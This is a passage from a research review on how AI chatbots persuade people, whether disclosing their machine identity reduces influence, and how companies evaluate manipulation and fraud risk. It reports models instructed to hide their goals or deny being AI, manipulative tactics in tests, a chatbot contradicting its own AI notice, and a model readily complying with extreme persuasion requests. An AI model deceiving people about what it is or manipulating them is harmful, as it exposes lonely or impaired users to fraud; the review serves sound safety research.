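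Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, followed a similar procedure with conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points among participants told they were debating an AI and by 13 among those told they were debating a student, journalist or trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, since people might feel less judged by a machine. The same LLM wrote the replies in both groups, with the same instructions to sound human. To make the claim that participants were debating a human believable, the researchers added delays and ran the experiment only during office hours.

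However, they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of those given the human label. People who believe the human label may be easier to persuade in general, and the AI group still included people who would have doubted it. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, counting them would have reduced the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, the gap would have been under 2 points. The human label probably helped, but less than the published comparison suggests.

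Ballot and colleagues think their result may differ from Boissin's because their topic, health, matters more to people personally, or because distrust of AI has grown. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the gap in persuasion between the two. But they gave these ratings after the debate, so they may have rated the AI as less neutral because it had just argued with them.

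Some of the advantage of a human label may come from perceived expertise. In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel and colleagues (2025) had 1,690 Americans talk to ChatGPT, but told each of them that they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow survey respondent. ChatGPT reduced certainty in false or unsupported beliefs significantly more under the expert label than under the fellow-respondent label, whereas the ChatGPT label had no such advantage. A human label without expertise apparently added little. Expertise can't explain Ballot and colleagues' result, though, since a communication student has little authority on vaccines.

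### Stating what the machine wants

Learning what a speaker wants may change people's reactions more than learning that it is a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers varied only the disclosure about the chatbot that participants received outside the chat. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone and no access to the disclosure.

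| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A card and a banner identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The most detailed card included the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, and a quotation of its instructions, including the order not to reveal its goal. Participants who saw this card silently argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were hardly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they hadn't simply lost interest.

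The AI label alone had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But this result provides almost no evidence about the effect of being taken for a human, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The label therefore had few mistaken beliefs to correct. Even if learning the truth had eliminated the entire 12.6-point effect for the roughly 2% who might have been mistaken, the average would have fallen by only a quarter of a point.

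The result for stated intent is more useful here, because someone who takes a machine for a friendly stranger usually also misses that an operator has given it a goal. Participants already knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, yet the detailed card still halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. It is unclear which part of the card caused this. The instruction to hide the goal may have alarmed people more than the goal itself. The study also had no human canvasser for comparison, and a canvasser who had to show people the same instructions might have lost just as much influence.

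Warnings about what a machine is doing don't always work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those people trusted it a little less and found it less objective than the others did, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. Perhaps people find it harder to argue against a machine that takes their side than against one that challenges their opinion.

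### Awards from strangers on Reddit

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested human and bot labels on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave Reddit users small symbolic awards for their posts and comments. The awards came from either a human-looking account that greeted users with "Hi, Reddit stranger" or an obvious bot account that greeted them with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message then praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery.

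Recipients were significantly more likely to send a private reply, usually a thank-you, when the giver seemed human. But users who received an award from either kind of account did not post more in the next 12 hours than users who received none. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make recipients post less.

That last finding is weak. Oda and colleagues planned to adjust for the number of comparisons but reported unadjusted results. The strongest evidence that the bot's lottery awards reduced posting (p = 0.009) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing eight kinds of award with no award. The experiment may also have been too small to detect modest effects, since activity on Reddit varies greatly from day to day. The result for private replies is more informative because fraudsters often need to start a private conversation first.

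### What does the persuading

The experiments disagree less once one considers what the machine was offering.

| Experiment | What people received | Gain from a human label |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | A sales call | About five times as many purchases |
| Gallegos and colleagues | A written policy argument | 1.0 point out of 100, possibly none |
| Boissin and colleagues | A factual debate about a belief | None detected |
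| Ballot and colleagues | A factual debate about COVID-19 | 5.9 points out of 100 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Answers to personal questions | About 0.7 points of closeness on a nine-step scale |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Moves in a game | About ten percentage points more cooperation |

An argument gives reasons, so readers can respond to it without caring much about its author, but a headline has no room for reasons. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that an AI label made people think headlines were less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments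 partly offset this effect.

Readers probably don't judge arguments purely on their merits. Most people who read a message about geoengineering can't check its facts, so they have to trust whoever supplied them. The labels may have made little difference to Gallegos and colleagues' participants because they trusted an "expert AI model" about as much as a policy expert. Ballot and colleagues recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. These participants found the AI less neutral, and a factual debate then worked less well under the AI label. If trust in AI falls, disclosing that an argument came from AI may weaken it more than it does now.

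There is fairly good evidence that people feel more warmth from a speaker they believe is human. Besides the experiments on closeness and on feeling heard, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people rated medical advice as more empathic and more reliable when they thought a human had written it (d = 0.27 and 0.28, both small effects). It is less certain that a speaker who seems less warm also has less influence. Kleinert and colleagues tried to measure trust with real money, but nearly half of the participants handed over the maximum, which left little room to see a difference. Luo and colleagues connect lower perceived empathy to lost sales, but their customers also thought the bot knew less.

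The claim that personal testimony persuades more when it is taken for a human's is an inference, because none of the experiments in the table presented a first-person story as human to some people and as AI to others. In *Know Your Author* (2026), labels made no significant difference to how readers rated short stories, but readers of fiction don't need the events to have happened to the author. The first-person claims of the undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView would have lost their value as evidence if they had been labeled as AI. Gallegos and colleagues also expect that labels could reduce the persuasiveness of AI messages more if the messages become more personal and human-like.

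The case for apparent consensus is also an inference, but simple arithmetic shows how much a false consensus could mislead readers. Suppose that one honest, independent review doubles the odds that a restaurant is good. Ten such reviews would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one operator's machine wrote all ten, together they should at most double the odds, as a single review would. A reader who takes the accounts for ten people therefore overestimates the evidence about 500-fold. Real readers don't multiply odds like this, and real reviewers influence each other, but the error grows with every extra account.

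A human label can also help before any persuasion begins. In most of these experiments, the researchers paid people to read the message or stay in the conversation. Outside the laboratory,

average influence = share of people who keep listening × average change among those who do

Disclosing that a speaker is a machine could reduce its influence simply because fewer people would listen. Suppose an argument moves listeners by 12 points whether or not they know a machine is making it. If 60% of people would hear out a human but only 20% would hear out a machine, disclosure cuts the average influence from 7.2 points to 2.4. The short calls in Luo and colleagues' study and the missing thank-you messages on Reddit both suggest that people give machines less time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their experiment can't measure this effect, because every participant had to complete at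 least two rounds of chat.

### Machines that people recognise

A machine can be very persuasive even when people know it is a machine. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and it still moved them by about 13 points. The effect would probably be smaller on an average topic, because the researchers chose 60 issues on which persuasion had worked well in a UK experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), where the chatbot moved people by between 10 and 21 points.

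Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused the most effective instructions for supplying information from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. These told the model to lead with new facts and evidence and to avoid emotional appeals. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite studies in which the effects of such conversations lasted for weeks, and others in which LLMs matched or outperformed human persuaders. Telling people that they are talking to a machine seems to do little to weaken this kind of persuasion.

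A chatbot can also change what people choose when they know it is a chatbot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers pick an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and promoted those books in different ways.

| How the sponsored books reached readers | Share who chose one |
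|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Recommended by a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Recommended by a chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The chatbot had little effect on readers' choices unless it promoted the books. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference, although the experiment can't rule out a reduction of around 12 percentage points. When the chatbot tried to hide its sales effort, it was less persuasive, presumably because it had to be more restrained, but the steering was also harder to spot. Only 14.6% of readers reported any bias in that case, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot didn't try to hide the promotion.

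These readers could know they were using a chatbot and still not notice that it was working for someone else. A bookseller or a political campaign may therefore gain little from giving its chatbot a human name, as long as people are willing to talk to it. A romance scammer has much more to lose from disclosure. "Michael", a supposed soldier, asked Eve for £1,200 to come and join her, a request that would have made little sense from an openly labelled chatbot.

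## What evaluations of AI persuasion should measure

Before releasing a model, a company would want to know how well the model could play "Michael", the supposed soldier who took Eve's money. Current tests reveal little about this because most of them measure how far a chatbot shifts the opinions of people who know it is a chatbot and have little to lose.

### What companies and governments test now

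Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards, includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and this would probably cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. That defence is weaker if people don't realise they are talking to a machine.

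*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 crowd workers in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two dietary supplements. About a third read six cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five turns while it pursued a hidden goal, such as getting them to pick the riskier fund.

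The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises, in half of the chats and not to deceive anyone in the other half. In the policy experiments, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies containing such a tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it did not make the model significantly more persuasive. Participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to adopt the model's position. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

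Akbulut and colleagues did measure some behaviour. Participants could put part of a small bonus (£3 in the British policy experiments) towards a cause, an investment or a supplement. The chatbot's effects compared with the cards were largest in finance and smallest in health. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so one test in one country isn't enough to establish how persuasive a model is.

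In the finance and health experiments, the researchers introduced the chatbot as part of a new AI platform, so participants knew they were dealing with a machine. In the policy experiments, they also barred participants from leaving the browser window, because participants could otherwise have discovered that the non-profits asking for donations did not exist. A real target can look things up, so this rule removed an important defence.

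Google DeepMind has continued this work with newer models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation against the threshold and includes independent external testing for it.

OpenAI has moved away from testing persuasion before release. Its first rules for severe risks, from 2023, covered persuasion, but the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations into misuse. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after a model came close to a critical level of hacking ability.

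In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU. The framework includes harmful manipulation but sets no capability levels for it, and OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

An unnamed AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, which is one reason to monitor it afterwards. Monitoring can also pick up conversations that last for months and involve people who are really lonely, which no five-turn experiment can. But OpenAI sees only what passes through its own systems. It can't see a bank transfer, or tell whether a victim suspected they were talking to a machine if they never wrote about it. It also can't monitor a model that a fraudster has downloaded. Even on its own systems, victims may lose money before OpenAI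 notices anything.

OpenAI's idea of severe harm is also a poor fit for fraud. Its examples are more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A fraud operation that took £5,000 from each of 300,000 unconnected people would cause more than $1 billion in losses, but it is unclear whether it would count as a single incident.

Anthropic left persuasion out of the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to these frameworks, because it thought nobody yet understood the capability well enough. It does test how its models behave in fraud. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Greenberg, Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately 97% of the time in simulated romance scams. That result doesn't measure how many people would fall for the scam in the remaining cases.

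The UK AI Security Institute has studied persuasion and disclosure separately. Its researcher Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues measured how far chatbots shifted political attitudes, while *RealityTest* measured whether models admit to being machines. Neither study shows whether a model persuades more people when it denies being a machine.

The table compares three experiments with human participants. The second is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study of persuasive intent, which followed Hackenburg's design. The third is the trial by Gressel and colleagues.

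| Experiment | Participants | Length | Did they know about the AI? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro | 10,101 crowd workers | At least five turns | Yes, at least in finance and health | Stated beliefs, small choices about money |
| Arguments for UK policies | 1,500 UK adults | Two to six turns | 98% to 99% did | Stated attitudes |
| A week of texting | 22 volunteers | Seven days | No, researchers said both partners were people | Trust ratings, installing an app |

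### Why the results are hard to apply to fraud

These conditions bias the results in different directions. A participant who knows that she is in a study of AI may be more sceptical than someone texting with a stranger. But the researchers pay her to finish the conversation, which many real targets would abandon. She may also part with a £3 bonus more easily than with her own savings. In five turns, the model has little time to earn her trust, but it also has fewer chances to make a mistake, such as forgetting her name. An evaluator therefore can't treat the result as a minimum or a maximum for what would happen outside the laboratory.

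She also has no reason to want the chatbot to be a person, so an experiment on investment funds can't show how such a wish would affect her judgement.

Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose a chatbot raises participants' willingness to send money by an average of one point on a 100-point scale. That could mean everyone moved by one point, which would hardly matter, or that 2% of participants moved by 50 points and nobody else moved at all. In the second case, those few people might be about to lose their savings.

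Akbulut and colleagues compare the chatbot with the cards using odds ratios, which can also hide the scale of an effect. An odds ratio of 2 could mean that the share of people who invest rises from 1% to 2%, or from 30% to 46%. An estimate of harm has to start from the underlying counts, which Akbulut and colleagues also publish.

### A simple model of harm

The total harm from a persuasive system depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how persuasive it is:

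harm = N × e × c × L

where N is the number of people contacted, e is the share who engage, c is the share of those who comply and L is the average loss per person who complies. Compliance is itself an average over people who suspect a machine and people who don't:

c = s × c₁ + (1 − s) × c₂

where s is the share of engaged people who suspect a machine, c₁ is their rate of compliance and c₂ is the rate among everyone else.

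In an example with invented figures, a fraudster's chatbot contacts a million people, and 5% of them engage. A fifth of those who engage suspect a machine, and 0.25% of this group pay, compared with 1% of the others. Average compliance is then 0.2 × 0.25% + 0.8 × 1%, or 0.85%, so 425 of the 50,000 people who engage pay. If they lose £5,000 each on average, the total harm is £2,125,000.

Suppose a bookseller's chatbot also talks to 50,000 people and persuades 40% of them to buy a book they will regret, at a cost of £2 each. This chatbot is 47 times as persuasive as the fraudster's, but the total loss is only £40,000. An evaluation that ranked the two by the share of people they persuade would put them in the wrong order.

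The average loss could hide much larger losses among a few victims. Suppose 400 of the fraudster's victims lose £1,000 each and the other 25 lose £69,000 each. The average is still £5,000, but those 25 people account for 81% of the money. They are one in 2,000 of the people who engage, so an experiment with 1,000 participants would more likely than not include none of them.

Small trials can therefore be falsely reassuring. If none of n participants complies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If nobody complied in a trial of 100 people, the rate could still be 3%, which would mean losses of £7.5 million in this example. Ruling out the 0.85% rate would take a trial of about 350 people in which nobody complied.

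The model can also estimate how much fraud would be prevented by complete disclosure, where everyone who engages knows from the start that the other party is a machine. The estimate depends heavily on what people do once they know and how the fraudster responds.

| Effect of complete disclosure | Engage | Comply | Total loss | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody behaves differently | 5% | 0.85% | £2,125,000 | 0% |
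| Everyone becomes as cautious as those who suspected | 5% | 0.25% | £625,000 | 71% |
| The same, and fewer people engage | 2% | 0.25% | £250,000 | 88% |
| Nobody pays a machine | 5% | 0% | £0 | 100% |
| Nobody pays a machine, so the fraudster hires people, who contact 200,000 targets | 5% | 1% | £500,000 | 76% |

People in the experiments on policy arguments behaved much as in the first row. Romance scams probably come closest to the last row, because scam operations already employ people who could write the messages instead, though to fewer targets.

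Comparing people who suspected a machine with people who didn't, as the second row does, is a bad way to estimate the effect of disclosure, because those who suspected may be warier people who would have kept their money anyway. If that explains the whole difference between 0.25% and 1%, the first row is correct and disclosure prevents nothing.

The terms also affect each other. For example, if machines make conversations cheaper, a fraudster has less need for Herley's filter and can use a more plausible opening, which raises the share of people who engage. An evaluator who measures only a model's persuasiveness and holds everything else fixed would miss this effect.

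### A trial that could fill in the numbers

A better evaluation would estimate as many of these terms as it ethically can. Researchers would recruit people who want what the persona offers, such as someone to practise a language with or talk to in the evening. They would describe the study truthfully but incompletely, as research on how people get to know each other by text.

They would then randomly vary the stated source, as in the two-by-two experiments. One group would hear nothing about what their partner is, and a second would learn at the start that it is an AI. A third would also learn what the operator has told it to achieve, because in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment stating the goal reduced persuasion but the AI label alone did not. A fourth group would talk to real people, also without being told what their partner is.

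Comparing the unlabelled group with the labelled one gives the effect of disclosure directly. Researchers don't need to know who suspected what for this comparison, because they assigned the label at random. But they need to know it to predict what would happen elsewhere, where more or fewer people might notice the machine without help. If the label works only by telling people that their partner is a machine, then

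effect of knowing = difference in compliance ÷ difference in the share who know

Suppose 10% of the unlabelled group and 7% of the labelled group comply, and 20% and 95% respectively know they are talking to a machine. Dividing the difference in compliance (3 percentage points) by the difference in the share who know (0.75) gives the effect of knowing, which is a 4-percentage-point reduction in compliance. This formula is of little use when nearly everyone already recognises the chatbot without a label, because the difference in the share who know is then close to zero. It would also mislead if the label affected compliance in some other way, such as by making people think about fraud in general.

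The trial should last at least a week, and preferably several, because trust takes time to build and so does evidence that something is wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. An experiment that ends after six turns can't detect that change.

A long trial need not be very expensive. Reliably detecting a fall in compliance from 10% to 7% would take about 2,700 people, split evenly between the two groups. Paying them £10 an hour for 15 minutes a day over a week would cost about £47,000. Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than three times as many people, though for much shorter sessions.

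Participants should get their full payment even if they stop replying, so that the number who leave measures engagement. Gressel and colleagues lost ten of the 32 people who started their main study. Such losses, a nuisance in most experiments, help to estimate how many people a fraudster would lose.

Evaluations should mainly measure what people do. Researchers could make a series of small requests, such as moving to another app, installing a program, giving up part of a bonus and then giving up more of it. They should report both average compliance and how many people agree to every request, because those people resemble the ones who would lose most in a real fraud. Participants should also be free to search for the partner's photograph, ask a friend or propose a phone call, and researchers should record whether they do.

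Researchers should test what the model says when people ask what it is. Some participants won't ask, so researchers should also put the human-written questions from RealityTest to the same model with the same persona. They should count evasive answers separately from claims to be human, because the two may have different effects on someone who is about to send money.

Evaluations should give the model the instructions a fraudster would give it, including an order to hide that it is an AI. A company that tests its model only with benign instructions won't learn how it behaves when a fraudster uses it.

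### How to ask about suspicion

Asking participants whether they thought their partner was an AI plants the idea. Asking them to recall whether they suspected it earlier doesn't solve the problem, because they could misremember. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label said afterwards that they had seen one, and people could just as easily misremember whether they had been suspicious.

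Researchers can reduce the problem by asking open questions first, then gradually more specific ones. Each question would appear on its own screen, and participants would not be able to change earlier answers.

| Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| "How did the conversations go?" | Doubts strong enough for people to mention unprompted |
| "How would you describe your partner to a friend?" | Whether they give the partner a job, an age or a family |
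| "Did anything seem odd?" | Cues they noticed but may have explained away |
| "Did you ever doubt that your partner was who they seemed to be?" | Doubts about identity, including fear of a human impostor |
| "Did you ever wonder whether it was a computer program? If so, when, and what did you do?" | Suspicion of a machine, and its effect on behaviour |
| "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that your partner was a program?" | How strong the suspicion is now |

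Open questions will miss some people who had doubts, and specific questions will create doubts in some people who had none. The true share of doubters probably lies between the shares found by the first and fifth questions. Researchers should ask participants for a few full sentences, because about a third of the open descriptions in Boissin and colleagues' experiment were too short to classify.

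The group with human partners helps show how much suspicion the questions themselves produce. If 30% of people with a machine partner say they wondered whether they were talking to a program, but so do 18% of people with a human partner, then much of the reported suspicion has little to do with the machine.

All of these questions should come after the last request, since someone who has just considered whether their partner is a program may refuse to install its app. Researchers could ask a random tenth of participants halfway through instead, and compare their later compliance with everyone else's to measure how much the questions themselves protect people. Researchers could also check the messages sent during the trial, because participants wrote them before anyone asked. If a participant typed "you reply very fast" on the second day, she noticed something, even if she doesn't remember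 it at the end.

### How far researchers may deceive people

A trial like this misleads people about something that matters to them. Akbulut and colleagues rule out causing real harm in an experiment, which limits what anyone can learn about people who lose a great deal. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to run ethical tests on topics such as deeply held personal beliefs. She also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

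Some deception is already normal in this research. Google DeepMind's experiments used invented charities, funds and supplements, and a fake chance to invest a bonus. The company's ethics committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Afterwards participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it. Since researchers already mislead participants in these ways, the objection to hiding the machine has to be that a fake friend can hurt people more than a fake charity can.

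Nobody told the users of r/ChangeMyView that they were in the Zurich experiment, so they could not withdraw from it. Jaidka and Ahmed's later analysis was exempt from ethics review because it covered the machines' public comments and no personal information about users.

One compromise is to get consent in advance. Volunteers would join a panel knowing that researchers would contact them at some point in the next six months, without identifying themselves, and might mislead them about who was writing. Volunteers could exclude topics such as bereavement and leave whenever they liked. Ethicists call this authorised deception. It respects people's choices much better than covert posting does, but it may make them suspicious of every new message. Researchers could check this by contacting some volunteers after a week and others after five months, then comparing how many in each group suspect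 a machine.

The volunteers would still be unusual. People who agree to let strangers deceive them may be more curious or confident than most, and someone who has just lost money to a fraud would probably decline. Pressing such people to join would be wrong, but without them researchers would learn less about those at greatest risk.

Telling participants the truth afterwards can do harm. If a lonely man has confided in his chat partner for three weeks, learning that it was a machine takes away someone he likes, and no explanation can fully undo that. A researcher should probably read the messages every day and end the trial for any participant who falls in love or mentions despair. But this would remove the people most likely to send large sums, so the trial would underestimate the harm.

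Researchers could avoid lying by telling different groups that 10%, 50% or 90% of partners are machines, and making each statement true. This would show how compliance changes as people expect more machines. However, even the 10% group would have been told that some partners are machines, so researchers could only guess from its behaviour how people act when the possibility never occurs to them.

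These drawbacks have to be weighed against the risk of not knowing how well AI can persuade people. Fraudsters don't need an ethics committee's approval, and some will have the same conversations with people who never agreed to take part. That is a reason to run a careful trial with a modest number of volunteers, but not to repeat it for every new model.

### Simulated participants

Replacing human participants with LLMs avoids most of these problems. Nobody gets hurt, a company can run thousands of month-long conversations overnight, and researchers can study requests they could never make of a person.

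Simulation works best for measuring what a model is willing to do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to test whether models would try to persuade someone on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, so no one was exposed to the messages. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any tricks to get past its safeguards.

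A model's willingness to persuade doesn't show whether it succeeds. Tests with simulated targets could show this only if the targets reacted as people do, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations about public policy, the persuading model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently.

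Simulated people also ask a narrower range of questions than real people do. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues compared questions people asked to find out whether they were talking to an AI against 100 generated by models. They scored how much the questions in each set differed in meaning. The human questions averaged 0.85 and the generated ones 0.53. A model could therefore learn to pass as human with simulated targets and still be detected by real people, or the reverse.

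Suspicion is probably the hardest thing to simulate. GPT-5 did far better than people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so a simulated victim based on such a model might notice signs that a person would miss, making the machine look less deceptive than it is. Researchers could instruct the simulated victim to be trusting, but then they would be choosing the result. The simulated victim also has no savings to lose and doesn't dread an evening alone, so its decision to pay is weak evidence about Eve's.

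Simulations could still reduce the number of people researchers have to deceive. A company could run simulated conversations with many versions of a model and persona, then test only a few with volunteers, including some that had scored badly. If the simulation ranked those few in the same order as the tests with volunteers, the company would have some reason to trust it for similar models. The company would need to check again whenever it changed the model that plays the victim. It would also still know very little about rare, large losses, such as those of the one person in 2,000 who loses £69,000.

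## What disclosure rules, training and verification can do

An evaluation can show that a model would make a convincing "Michael", but protection from him has to come from laws, the platforms and banks people use, or people themselves. Most safeguards try to help people notice that they are talking to a machine, but a few work even if nobody notices.

### Disclosure laws

The broadest rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems meant to interact directly with people. Providers, the companies that develop such a system or market it under their own name, must design it so that people are clearly told they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. Providers are exempt if this is obvious from the context to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The law also exempts some systems that authorities use to detect or investigate crime.

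This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Fadilpašić (2026) points out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that it left the chatbot rule in place. Komsitsky (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global turnover. In July, the Commission published guidelines that the law firm CMS describes as non-binding.

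The exception for obvious cases could become a loophole. It probably covers a chat window headed "AI assistant", but it should not cover "Sophie" from the letting agency, because even people who are looking for a machine often can't recognise one from text. An observant person is also the wrong standard for someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, whose thinking was impaired. Under the Act's preamble, providers should consider age and disability, but only if they intend the system for such users.

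California's 2018 bot law is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only when the aim is to deceive them about a message's content in order to sell something or influence a vote. The undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView argued about topics such as school detention, so the law would probably not have covered most of their comments. The law also defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or nearly all automated, so it would not cover a scam worker who pastes in ChatGPT's sentences by hand.

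California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is an AI. For users the operator knows are minors, the notice must reappear at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Such a law might not have saved Wongbandue, because his chat already included an AI notice and the chatbot contradicted it.

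These laws would help the tenant most. A letting agency has a name, an address and a reputation to protect, so it is likely to comply, and a single line from Sophie would tell the tenant that Sophie is a bot, which the tenant never thought to ask. The man selling his bicycle would benefit too if the bot belonged to an honest dealer. A label would probably change little for the gardener or the customer who apologised to a support chatbot. Even people who accept a label may not act on it. In earlier experiments, a sales bot lost most of its sales when it was disclosed as a bot, but disclosure hardly weakened policy arguments.

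Disclosure laws do little to deter fraudsters, who already risk prison. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams are caught. At that rate, the expected cost of even a €15 million fine is at most €7,500, and few fraudsters could be made to pay the fine.

Labelling honest chatbots could even help fraudsters a little. Suppose a site has 1,000 accounts, including 80 honest chatbots and 20 fraudulent ones, so that one account in ten is a machine. Once the honest chatbots are labelled, only 20 of the 920 unlabelled accounts, or about 2%, are machines. Users then have better reason to assume that an unlabelled account is human, even though every unlabelled machine is fraudulent. Labels do help the site, because it can remove any unlabelled machine it finds without first working out its purpose.

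### Teaching people to spot machines

Training might help the bicycle seller, who wondered whether his buyer was a bot but trusted spelling mistakes and slang. Some evidence suggests that people can get better at recognizing machine-written text. In 2025, Jiří Milička and colleagues showed 255 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Some participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. They became significantly more accurate and got better at judging when they might be wrong. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. But every pair included a machine-written text, so the experiment can't show whether training leads people to mistake more humans for machines.

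*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared people who received feedback with simple software trained on equally few examples. The people were better at telling whether a human or an AI had estimated the colours in a picture, but the software was better on two other visual tasks. Practice therefore seems to help with some kinds of evidence, but neither experiment trained people in live conversation.

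*Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes middle-school pupils who played a live group game with AI players among them. At first, some pupils voted out classmates because their spelling and grammar were correct. One pupil voted out two humans in the first round. With more experience, the pupils noticed that the AI players repeated themselves, talked only about what the pupils had told them and rarely accused anyone. But the pupils had learned the weaknesses of one system, and its designers could instruct the next version to accuse people.

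Training also can't help if the conversation contains almost no usable evidence. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked in online groups of three and then judged whether their teammates were human. Their sensitivity (d') at telling humans from AI was 0.117, so low that it could have been zero.

At a d' of 0.117, a general warning to be suspicious mostly leads people to accuse more partners, whether human or machine. Suppose a warning raises the share of machines people correctly identify from 30% to 60%. The share of humans they mistake for machines would then rise from 26% to 55%. Among 1,000 partners, 50 of them machines, people would catch 15 more machines and wrongly accuse about 280 more humans.

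Other people's caution harms humans who are mistaken for machines. Some clients of the Indian crisis helpline who suspected their human counsellor of being an AI ended the conversation. Suspicion can also keep people from getting a fair hearing. *A moral Turing test* reports that participants agreed less with judgements they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them. If adults make the same mistake as the pupils, people who write carefully will be harmed most.

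Training people to spot machines would do little for the tenant, who had no reason to look for one. The gardener had already noticed good evidence. Both might benefit more from a rule about what to check before sending money, which they could follow without forming an opinion about the person or machine they were talking to.

### Software that looks for machines

Software can examine every conversation without waiting for someone to become suspicious. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. In each pair, the software had to pick the conversation with the human witness. The people who had played the games were right 55% of the time.

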